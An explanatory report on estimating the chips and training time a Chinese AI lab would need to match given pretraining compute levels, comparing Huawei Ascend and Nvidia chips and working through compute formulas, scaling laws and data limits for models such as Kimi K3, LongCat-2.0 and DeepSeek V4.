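# Estimating how much hardware a Chinese AI lab needs to reach a given pretraining scale

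## What the estimate asks and the quantities it uses

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which thousands of specialised chips carry out over weeks or months. Anyone who knows the size of the model and the speed of the chips can estimate how much hardware the training needs. For China, the question is usually how many chips a lab needs, and how long it must run them, to train a model on the scale of a leading American one. The lab can buy Huawei's Ascend chips, may own some Nvidia chips, and may rent others abroad.

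Officials who write export controls use the estimate to judge how much a given limit on chips would hold back a Chinese developer. Forecasters use it to judge when Chinese models will reach a given level, and the labs use it to decide whether to start a run on the chips they have or wait for better ones. All three groups have reason to want the estimate in December 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the frontier by three to six months, and warned that the Chinese gap could grow to nine months. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The US Department of Commerce had also just tightened its rules on foreign data centres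 that rent computing capacity to Chinese firms.

### Models and chips

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions slightly. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant. "Pretraining scale" here means the amount of arithmetic in the main pretraining run, excluding post-training and earlier experiments.

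Many current models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which part of the network is divided into many parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for instance, has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion, its active parameters, for any one token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of active parameters, while the memory the model takes up depends on the total number.

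An AI chip has a logic die, which holds the arithmetic units, and beside it stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory stores the parameters and other data and has to supply them fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. A chip's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), while a model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. For example, an Nvidia A100 is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

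A chip has several rated speeds, one for each number format. A 16-bit format is more precise than an 8-bit one, but each number takes twice the memory and needs larger multiplying circuits, so halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit ones. Huawei's Ascend 950DT reaches about 1,000 trillion at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4. An estimator has to use the speed for the format in which the run does most of its work, and using the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that Nvidia's A100 datasheet marks some speeds with an asterisk because they assume sparsity, meaning that the chip skips some of the multiplications. Peak speed in this report excludes the gain from sparsity.

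To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, divides a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, has no native 8-bit format, so Epoch divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 989 trillion. An Ascend 950DT comes to about half an H100e. The conversion compares only rated speed and leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software. Epoch thinks Huawei's chips probably perform below their H100e figures in practice, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

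### The hardware formula

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers need an agreed way of working out the number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer one in Annex A.2.1:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the duration of the run in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is the average utilization, the share of that peak speed the run achieves.

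Suppose a lab runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of an H100 in 16-bit work, and utilization is 40%. Then

C = 10⁴ × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For the Chinese lab, C is known and N is unknown, so the formula becomes N = C / (L × H × U). If the lab's chips are half as fast and everything else stays the same, it needs either twice as many chips (20,000) or twice as much time (200 days).

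The formula uses the number of chips and the duration only as a product, so total chip-hours can replace both. In one example, the European Commission takes a small language model whose developer reported 370,000 H100-hours, assumes 50% utilization and estimates that training took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format.

The definition of C is partly a matter of convention. For a model that may pose systemic risk, the Commission's total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. It need not include failed experiments, the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (distillation), or calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pretraining, partly because the known relations between compute and performance are based on pretraining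 compute.

Utilization (U) is the least certain input to the formula. A lab knows how many chips it ran and for how long, and the peak speed is on a datasheet, but an outsider usually has to guess U. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%.

U also covers two losses. The first occurs while the run is going, when chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations while the run is going. The second occurs when chips fail and the run stops. Engineers then restart from the last saved copy and redo the work done since. Productive time is the share of elapsed days in which the run makes lasting progress. If the 40% in the example is MFU and the lab also loses 10 of its 100 days, U falls to 36%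 and the total to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying peak speed by MFU and productive time gives a chip's delivered speed, here 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

It isn't always clear which losses a published MFU figure includes. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish legal language models trained on H100s, gives a median MFU of 20.3–20.7% for the smaller model, excluding time spent saving checkpoints and running validation. That is MFU in the strict sense, and someone working from calendar days would have to discount it further. Real values can also lie well outside the usual range. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 A100-hours, an average MFU of 21% in pretraining and less in later stages, and total training compute of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. An outsider who knew the chip-hours and assumed 40% MFU would have estimated 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much.

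A surprisingly high utilization figure also deserves suspicion. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) apply the Commission's formula to a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training Qwen3.5, and they use 85% utilization for the longest stage. According to Epoch's older guide, anything above 75% is very unlikely even on a single chip. The 85% may well measure how busy the chips were rather than MFU. By their own comparison, using 30% for every stage would have reduced their total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP by a factor of about 2.2.

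H and U are not independent either, which is easy to forget when swapping one chip for another in the formula. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, lists as a fallacy the belief that doubling peak speed halves training time. If memory is the bottleneck, training time depends on how fast the memory delivers data. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) works out the same limit for the links between chips. Let the workload perform I operations for every byte that the chips exchange, and let the links carry β bytes per second. The links then permit at most β × I operations per second, so

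U ≤ min(1, β × I / H).

Once the links between chips are the bottleneck, doubling a chip's H without improving the links halves its U, so the run finishes no sooner. A slower chip with good links can lose less of its rated speed, and Huawei is betting on this with its very large linked systems.

### Counting operations instead

The second route to C ignores the hardware and starts from the model. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters, in the so-called backward pass, costs about twice as much again. That gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token,

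C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For an MoE model P is the number of active parameters. The 10,000-chip run in the example could pretrain a dense model of about 290 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, since 6 × (2.9 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) is again 3.5 × 10²⁵.

Epoch AI prefers operation counting whenever a developer has published enough detail, because the hardware route typically needs an assumption about utilization. Operation counting is therefore the natural choice for Chinese labs that publish parameter and token counts. It doesn't give the number of chips a lab needs, so a hardware estimate uses operation counting to set the target and the hardware formula to convert that target into chips and days. When a developer has also disclosed chip-hours, dividing the operation count by the number of operations the chips could have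 performed at peak speed in that time gives a measured utilization, which can be applied to similar runs.

The Commission asks developers, who have their own logs, to estimate training compute to within 30%. Epoch works from outside and gives its top grade, "confident", to estimates that it expects, with 90% probability, to be within a factor of three either way. Its lowest grade allows a factor of about 31. GPT-4's estimate has that grade because Epoch relied on secondhand reports for the hardware and training duration. When details are scarce, Epoch can also infer compute from a model's benchmark scores.

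### Two meanings of "effective compute"

People who write about AI hardware use "effective compute" for two different quantities. The first includes improvements in algorithms as well as growth in physical compute. If researchers find a method that reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, then effective compute has doubled, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) puts it, even if the hardware hasn't changed. In an early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective training compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. This was the product of a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute and a 25-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency.

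*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from switching from an old method A to a new method A′ as f(C), where A′ with compute C / f(C) performs as well as A with compute C. This gain is the algorithmic multiplier. It depends on C because some improvements help large runs more than small ones, so a multiplier measured in a small experiment may not hold at the frontier. Heim and Koessler add that the multiplier always depends on how performance is measured, and that researchers haven't agreed on which measure to use.

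The second meaning concerns hardware. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, leonliao uses "system-level effective compute" for what many linked Ascend chips deliver together, and *EngGPT2* calls peak speed times utilization "effective throughput". Epoch's study of Huawei, however, applies "effective" to output in H100e, which measures rated speed before any losses.

Confusing these quantities can cause a large error in an estimate. At full rated speed, the 10,000 chips in the example would perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. After losses, they would perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the run's "effective compute" in the hardware sense. If the lab's methods are three times as efficient as those used for the model it wants to match, the run's effective compute in the algorithmic sense is about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the chips could perform even at full rated speed.

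From here on, "effective compute" refers only to training compute multiplied by the algorithmic multiplier. "Delivered speed" means the speed of the hardware after losses.

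## Setting the target: pretraining scale in FLOP

Questions about Chinese hardware usually start from a model, such as whether a lab could train another Kimi K3, or something as large as Grok 4, on Huawei chips. The hardware formula requires that model's pretraining compute in FLOP. When a developer publishes its parameter and token counts, this takes a single multiplication. Most leading American developers publish neither, and outside estimates of the same run have differed by a factor of ten.

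"A model like X" here means a model of the same pretraining scale, not necessarily an equally capable one. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) gives an example. In mid-2026 DeepSeek updated V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, without changing its architecture or size. Pretraining the larger model, V4-Pro, had taken about four times as much compute. According to DeepSeek, additional post-training put the updated V4-Flash well ahead of the April preview of V4-Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks.

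### What the formula counts and leaves out

Training compute in FLOP is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 go to the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and 4 go to the backward pass. The backward pass takes twice as much compute because each layer needs one multiplication to work out how to change its parameters and another to work out the error to pass to the previous layer. Each is as large as the multiplication in the forward pass.

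Epoch AI includes a factor for the number of passes over the data. Here, D is the total number of tokens the model processes, including repeats.

The largest computation the formula leaves out is usually attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The amount of computation grows with the number of earlier tokens. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the comparisons in one layer take 2 × h × t × (k + v) FLOP per token in the forward pass, where h is the number of attention heads (parallel sets of comparisons), t is the number of earlier tokens, and k and v are the lengths of the two lists of numbers that each head uses for a token.

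*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on both V4 models, gives enough detail to calculate this for V4-Pro, which has 61 layers and 128 heads of width 512. Suppose it used ordinary attention. In a sequence of 4,000 tokens, the average token has about 2,000 before it, so attention would add 33 billion FLOP per token to the 98 billion that the parameters need, an increase of about a third. The increase would be smaller for most models, because V4's heads are unusually wide. In a sequence of a million tokens, attention would need more than 80 times as many FLOP as the parameters.

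Labs don't train that way. V4 condenses every 4 or every 128 tokens into a single entry, depending on the layer. In the layers that condense every 4, each token is compared with only about a thousand selected entries. Labs also save the very long texts for late in the run. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card mentions hundreds of billions of tokens in million-token contexts, out of more than 35 trillion. If 500 billion tokens each took three times the usual compute, they would add about 3% to the run's compute.

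Routing tokens to experts takes very little arithmetic. In each layer, V4-Pro's router scores 384 experts from a list of 7,168 numbers. Over 61 layers, this takes about 0.3 billion FLOP per token, or 0.3% of the FLOP attributed to the parameters. Most of the overhead comes from sending each token to the chips that hold its experts, which takes time and so lowers utilization but doesn't change C.

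To save memory, chips can discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing the whole forward pass would raise the multiplier in C from 6 to 8, but DeepSeek recomputes only the operations that take less compute. By the usual convention, C excludes recomputation, which lowers MFU instead. Raising C for recomputation and then applying a measured MFU therefore counts it twice.

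The estimate can also be too high if the active parameter count includes embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. A model looks these up without multiplying anything, so Epoch AI assigns the lookup zero FLOP. LongCat-2.0 has 135 billion parameters in an extended embedding table, and any included in its active count would inflate the estimate.

Cunningham advises reading the formula's result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. That seems too cautious for a model with published counts, because if most of the training text is short, none of these omissions changes the result by anywhere near a factor of two.

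### LongCat-2.0, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

LongCat-2.0 comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which trained it on domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active. With 35 trillion tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 48 billion active parameters are an average. Cunningham gives a range of 33 to 56 billion, depending on how complex the input is, but over trillions of tokens only the average matters. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times too much. That mistake would place LongCat close to the largest American runs and lead to the conclusion that Meituan needed 33 times as many chips.

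Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is harder because one of the two inputs is missing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement gives 2.8 trillion parameters and says that the model selects 16 of 896 experts, but it gives no corpus size. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, puts the active parameters at 104 billion. Cunningham borrows LongCat's 35 trillion tokens as a working assumption, and the plain formula then gives

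C ≈ 6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cunningham's published estimate is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 10% higher. The article doesn't explain the difference. Either attention computation or a corpus of 38 trillion tokens could account for it.

The assumed corpus size affects the estimate far more than that tenth does. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot's previous generation had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training K3 on the same number of tokens would have taken only 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training it on 70 trillion would have taken 4.4 × 10²⁵. The best support for assuming 35 trillion is that other Chinese labs were using about that many in 2026. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

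| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,500 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 480 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 670 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 730 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 340 |

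The formula puts V4-Pro below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and LongCat-2.0 above it, but it isn't precise enough to establish that they fall on different sides. The European Commission also counts post-training compute, so V4-Pro's total could well exceed the threshold.

### American targets

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 20 times the estimate for Kimi K3. The figure covers total training compute, so it is probably somewhat high as a target for pretraining alone. It is also an outside estimate. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, alongside other estimates closer to 10²⁶.

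When a developer discloses nothing about a training run, analysts look for indirect evidence. For OpenAI's GPT-4, leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed to around 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. At full 16-bit speed, those chips could have performed about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilization of about a third.

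Sometimes a model's training compute can only be estimated from its cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch based its estimate for Claude Opus 4 on other Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably taken 1–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Opus 4 was a larger model of a later generation, so Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and marked the figure as speculative.

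Training compute can also be estimated from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known training compute, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and predicting their compute from the rest. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

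The largest error in Epoch's published examples is for a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train but was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ from its benchmark scores. The method can overestimate the compute behind an efficient model, so benchmarks are a poor guide to how much hardware an efficient lab used. Epoch also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer and may not follow the same curve, so it doesn't cover most leading models of 2026.

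*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. The method assumes that facts take up space in a model and that better training can't compress them away. For four Kimi models that each have a trillion parameters, its predictions range from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion, which is good for a method that needs only the model's answers. But it estimates total parameters, so calculating training compute also requires guessing the share of parameters that are active and the size of the training corpus. LongCat shows how much the active share can matter.

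For the largest models of 2026, hardware is therefore the most useful clue. At the end of 2025 a leading American lab may have had chips drawing one to two gigawatts under its own control. Suppose Anthropic gave 300 megawatts of that, enough for about 200,000 H100s, to a single run in 8-bit formats for three months at 40% utilization. Then

C ≈ (2 × 10⁵) × (7.9 × 10⁶) × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

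Anthropic might have used a run of this size to train Mythos 5, but the figure is speculative. Half as many chips would halve it, and so would 16-bit training.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of such growth from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so 1.3 × 10²⁷ is below the trend. But Epoch's Josh You told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a 10²⁷ FLOP run until 2027. He thought it would take at least 200,000 GPUs, which agrees with the calculation above. The doubt was whether a lab would commit that many, since OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and also needed them for users and experiments. American labs have added a great deal of capacity since then, which makes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP believable, though still not well supported.

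### The best model for a fixed budget

A lab that already has its chips starts with a rough FLOP budget and divides it between a larger model and more training text. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a 519-billion-parameter Korean model. The team had about four months and a fixed computing budget, so it first estimated the available FLOP and then chose the model size and number of tokens to fit.

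The classic answer dates from 2022. Until then labs had spent most of their added compute on larger models. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the final prediction error, or loss, with

loss = E + A / P^α + B / D^β.

E is the error that would remain however large the model. The second term shrinks as parameters increase, and the third as training tokens increase. For a fixed compute budget C = 6 × P × D, the loss is lowest when moving a little compute from parameters to tokens no longer helps, which is where α × A / P^α = β × B / D^β. The fitted exponents are both near 0.3, so P and D should each grow roughly with the square root of C. In practice, the best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter.

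The team tested the result with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens.

If r is the best number of tokens per parameter, then D = r × P and C = 6 × r × P², so

P = √(C / 6r) and D = √(r × C / 6).

For Kimi K3's 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and r = 20, this gives a dense model of about 450 billion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens. K3 is very different from that, partly because later measurements raised r. Meta's 2024 work on Llama 3 found r to be about 40 for a dense model at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

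Sparsity raises it further. "Sparsity" here means total parameters divided by active ones, which comes to 27 for K3 and 33 for LongCat. Small-scale experiments suggest that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times the dense value at a sparsity of 8, and six times at 30. That makes r about 120 and 240. An MoE model has many more parameters to train than it uses on any one token. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 selectable experts, so with 35 trillion tokens the average expert trains on only about 630 billion. (Sparsity also gets more out of each FLOP, an efficiency gain that belongs with the algorithmic multiplier.)

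At r = 240 tokens per active parameter, the optimal model for K3's compute budget would have 130 billion active parameters and train on 31 trillion tokens. K3 actually has 104 billion, so Moonshot's design is close to the optimum if the assumed corpus size is right. LongCat and V4-Pro used about three times the optimal number of tokens per active parameter. Their developers had a good reason to do so, since a model with fewer active parameters is cheaper to run.

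Departing from the best ratio of training tokens to parameters wastes little compute. If both exponents in the loss formula are 0.3, a lab that misses the best ratio by a factor of three needs about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

### Where the text runs out

The best number of tokens grows with the square root of the budget, and at some point a lab won't have that much text. Turning the formula for D around gives the budget at which this happens:

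C = 6 × D² / r.

With 35 trillion tokens and r = 240, the limit is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese lab with a corpus like LongCat's therefore has about enough text for another pretraining run the size of K3's. A run ten times larger would need about three times as much text.

A lab can train past this limit by repeating its text or making the model larger than would otherwise be best. At the same sparsity, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would ideally use 63 trillion tokens, 1.8 times the 35 trillion the lab has. One reasonable compromise is to split the shortfall evenly, making 1.34 passes over the text and raising the active parameters by the same factor, from 260 to 350 billion. The run still uses 10²⁶ FLOP, but the result is somewhat worse than a larger corpus would have allowed, because a model learns less from repeated text than from new text.

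The leading American labs don't publish the size of their training corpora. If one had 200 trillion distinct tokens, perhaps half from text and the rest from images, video and other sources, its data would limit a training run to 10²⁷ FLOP at a sparsity of 30 and twice that at a sparsity of 8. The largest runs of 2026 may therefore be close to the point where very sparse models run short of data.

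### Four targets for the hardware estimate

The chip calculations use four compute budgets. The lowest is Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3. The second is 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. Cunningham notes that people still use it as shorthand for "frontier", although a fixed number becomes a less useful measure of capability as designs change. The other two are Epoch's figure for Grok 4 and the speculative figure for the largest models of 2026. On the same chips at the same utilization, the highest budget takes 54 times as many chip-days as the lowest.

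| Target (FLOP) | Reference point | Best model at a sparsity of 8 | Best model at a sparsity of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Kimi K3 | 180 billion active, 22 trillion tokens | 130 billion active, 31 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁶ | US reporting threshold of 2023 | 370 billion active, 45 trillion tokens | 260 billion active, 63 trillion tokens |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 830 billion active, 100 trillion tokens | 590 billion active, 140 trillion tokens |
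| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Largest 2026 models (speculative) | 1.3 trillion active, 160 trillion tokens | 950 billion active, 230 trillion tokens |

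## Comparing Chinese and American chips

Converting a target in FLOP into a number of chips requires a speed for each chip. The estimate starts with the chip's peak speed in the number format the run will use. It then accounts for memory size, memory bandwidth and the speed of the links to other chips, because a chip that is weak on any of these is idle for more of the run.

Chipmakers usually quote speeds in PFLOP/s. One PFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, so the H100's 8-bit speed is 1.98 PFLOP/s. In the table, a dash means the chip has no floating-point hardware for that format.

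| Chip | 16-bit (PFLOP/s) | 8-bit (PFLOP/s) | 4-bit (PFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.40 | – | – | 64 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 (assumed) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 128 | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 (assumed) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 144 or 96 | 4.0 | 0.51 |
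| Nvidia H800 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | – | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | 8.8 |

The 910B row describes the fastest of at least four models that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in Huawei's documentation. The slowest reaches 0.28 PFLOP/s and has half the memory and bandwidth. The 910C's speed comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which puts a system of 384 chips at 300 PFLOP/s. The 950 series figures follow the roadmap in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. That roadmap gives no 16-bit speed for the 950s, so the table assumes it is half the 8-bit speed. The Nvidia speeds are Nvidia's own ratings.

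### Converting to H100-equivalents

At 8 bits, the 950DT equals 1.0 / 1.98 = 0.51 H100e and the B300 equals 4.5 / 1.98 = 2.3 H100e, so one B300 has the rated throughput of about four and a half 950DTs.

Epoch AI gives the B300 a lead of 6.75 to one over the Ascend 950DT because it compares the chips at 4 bits, where the B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOP/s and the 950DT reaches 2. At 8 bits the ratio is 4.5, since going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the 950DT's speed but triples the B300's. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit format, so the 4.5 ratio applies to a run like that. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that developers now train some newer models at 4 bits, which would favour Nvidia further.

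The table also gives Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, a higher H100e than its 2026 successor, the 950. Epoch AI's plausible explanation is that Huawei used smaller logic dies in the 950 because that chip depends much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC. SMIC's process produces more defects, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm².

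Whether the 910C or the 950DT is faster depends on the precision of the training run. The 910C is worth 0.79 of an H100 when both run at 16 bits. In an 8-bit run, the H100 doubles its speed but the 910C has to stay at 16 bits, so it is worth only 0.78 / 1.98 = 0.39 of an H100. The 950DT is then about a quarter faster than the 910C, though the 910C is probably faster at 16 bits.

### Memory and links

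Training takes far more memory than storing the model's parameters. In a common setup, each parameter needs about 16 bytes, which hold the parameter, its gradient, a higher-precision copy and two running averages used by the optimizer. For LongCat-2.0's 1.6 trillion parameters, this training state takes up 26 terabytes. One copy would fill 400 chips with 64 GB each, 200 Ascend 910Cs, or 89 B300s, not counting intermediate results. A cluster of 50,000 chips has room for many copies, so total memory is rarely the problem, but splitting each copy across more chips means they have to exchange more data.

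Memory size can also help identify a chip. Meituan didn't name the accelerators it used for LongCat, but said they had less memory than an H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham concludes that they were probably 910Bs or something similar. They can't have been 910Cs or 950s, he argues, because the versions considered all have more than the H800's 80 GB. This argument may be less conclusive in future, because the 950DT also comes in a version with less memory. Epoch AI expects the units shipping in 2026 to have 96 GB.

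Memory bandwidth matters less for pretraining than for serving a model to users. To generate text, a chip has to read the parameters from memory repeatedly, and it does little arithmetic with them each time. In pretraining, a chip uses each parameter on thousands of tokens at a time, so it does much more arithmetic per read. Huawei designed its two 950 chips around a similar distinction. They share a logic die, but the 950PR has cheaper memory with 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth. Huawei sells the 950PR for recommendation systems and for processing prompts, and designed the 950DT for training.

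ChinaTalk argues that a country with many weak chips would lose to one with fewer strong chips, even if each owned 2 million H100e, and gives memory bandwidth as one reason. Chinese chips have less bandwidth each, but at equal H100e the gap mostly disappears or reverses. The 950DT has 7.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth per H100e, the 910C has 4.1 and the B300 has 3.5. ChinaTalk's other two objections, about number formats and the network between chips, are stronger.

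The H800 is Nvidia's export version of the H100 for China. It has the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as one H100e, but Nvidia cut the bandwidth of its links to other chips from 900 to 400 GB/s to satisfy US rules. This hardly matters for a single chip, but it can slow training considerably when thousands of chips train an MoE model.

### Mistakes that change the answer by a factor of two

The easiest mistake is to compare a sparse speed with a dense one, because Nvidia's headline numbers often assume sparsity. ChinaTalk gives the B200, the B300's predecessor, a dense 8-bit speed of about 10 PFLOP/s. However, leonliao quotes figures of about 180 PFLOP/s at 16 bits for a rack of 72 B200s. That is 2.5 PFLOP/s per chip, or 5 at 8 bits, so the 10 is almost certainly the sparse speed. Dividing it by the 950DT's dense speed would suggest that a B200 equals ten Ascends, when the specifications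 support five.

Comparing speeds in different number formats has the same effect. A reader could mistake the 950DT's 2 PFLOP/s at 4 bits for parity with the H100's 1.98 PFLOP/s at 8 bits. An estimator also shouldn't double the 910C's 16-bit speed for an 8-bit pretraining run like DeepSeek's. DeepSeek has run finished models on the 910C by converting them to 8-bit integers, but 8-bit pretraining normally uses floating-point numbers.

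"Chip" can mean a single die or the finished package, which often holds two. Nvidia first called its Rubin rack NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it NVL72, counting packages. Before the change, Huawei's Eric Xu compared a planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs with the NVL144 in his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). He said the Huawei system would have 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times the computing power. Those ratios imply that one Rubin die has as much computing power as 8.5 Ascend packages, so a Rubin package, which holds two dies, has as much as 17.

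Nvidia's advertised link speeds add up both directions of traffic, and Huawei's probably do too. Epoch AI therefore halves them to get one-way speeds. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, goes from 1.8 TB/s to 0.9 TB/s, and Huawei's 950 goes from 2 TB/s to 1.0 TB/s.

Even a correctly quoted peak can depend on which units the maker counts. An Ascend core has matrix units, which do most of the computation in AI, and vector units, which handle the smaller steps in between. CSET found that Huawei counted only matrix units when it rated the original Ascend 910 at 0.32 PFLOP/s, but counted both types when it rated the 910B at 0.40. The original 910 reaches 0.34 when both types are counted, so a quarter of the advertised improvement came from the change in counting. The chips' names are also easy to confuse, because one model of the first-generation chip is called the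 "910 B", with a space.

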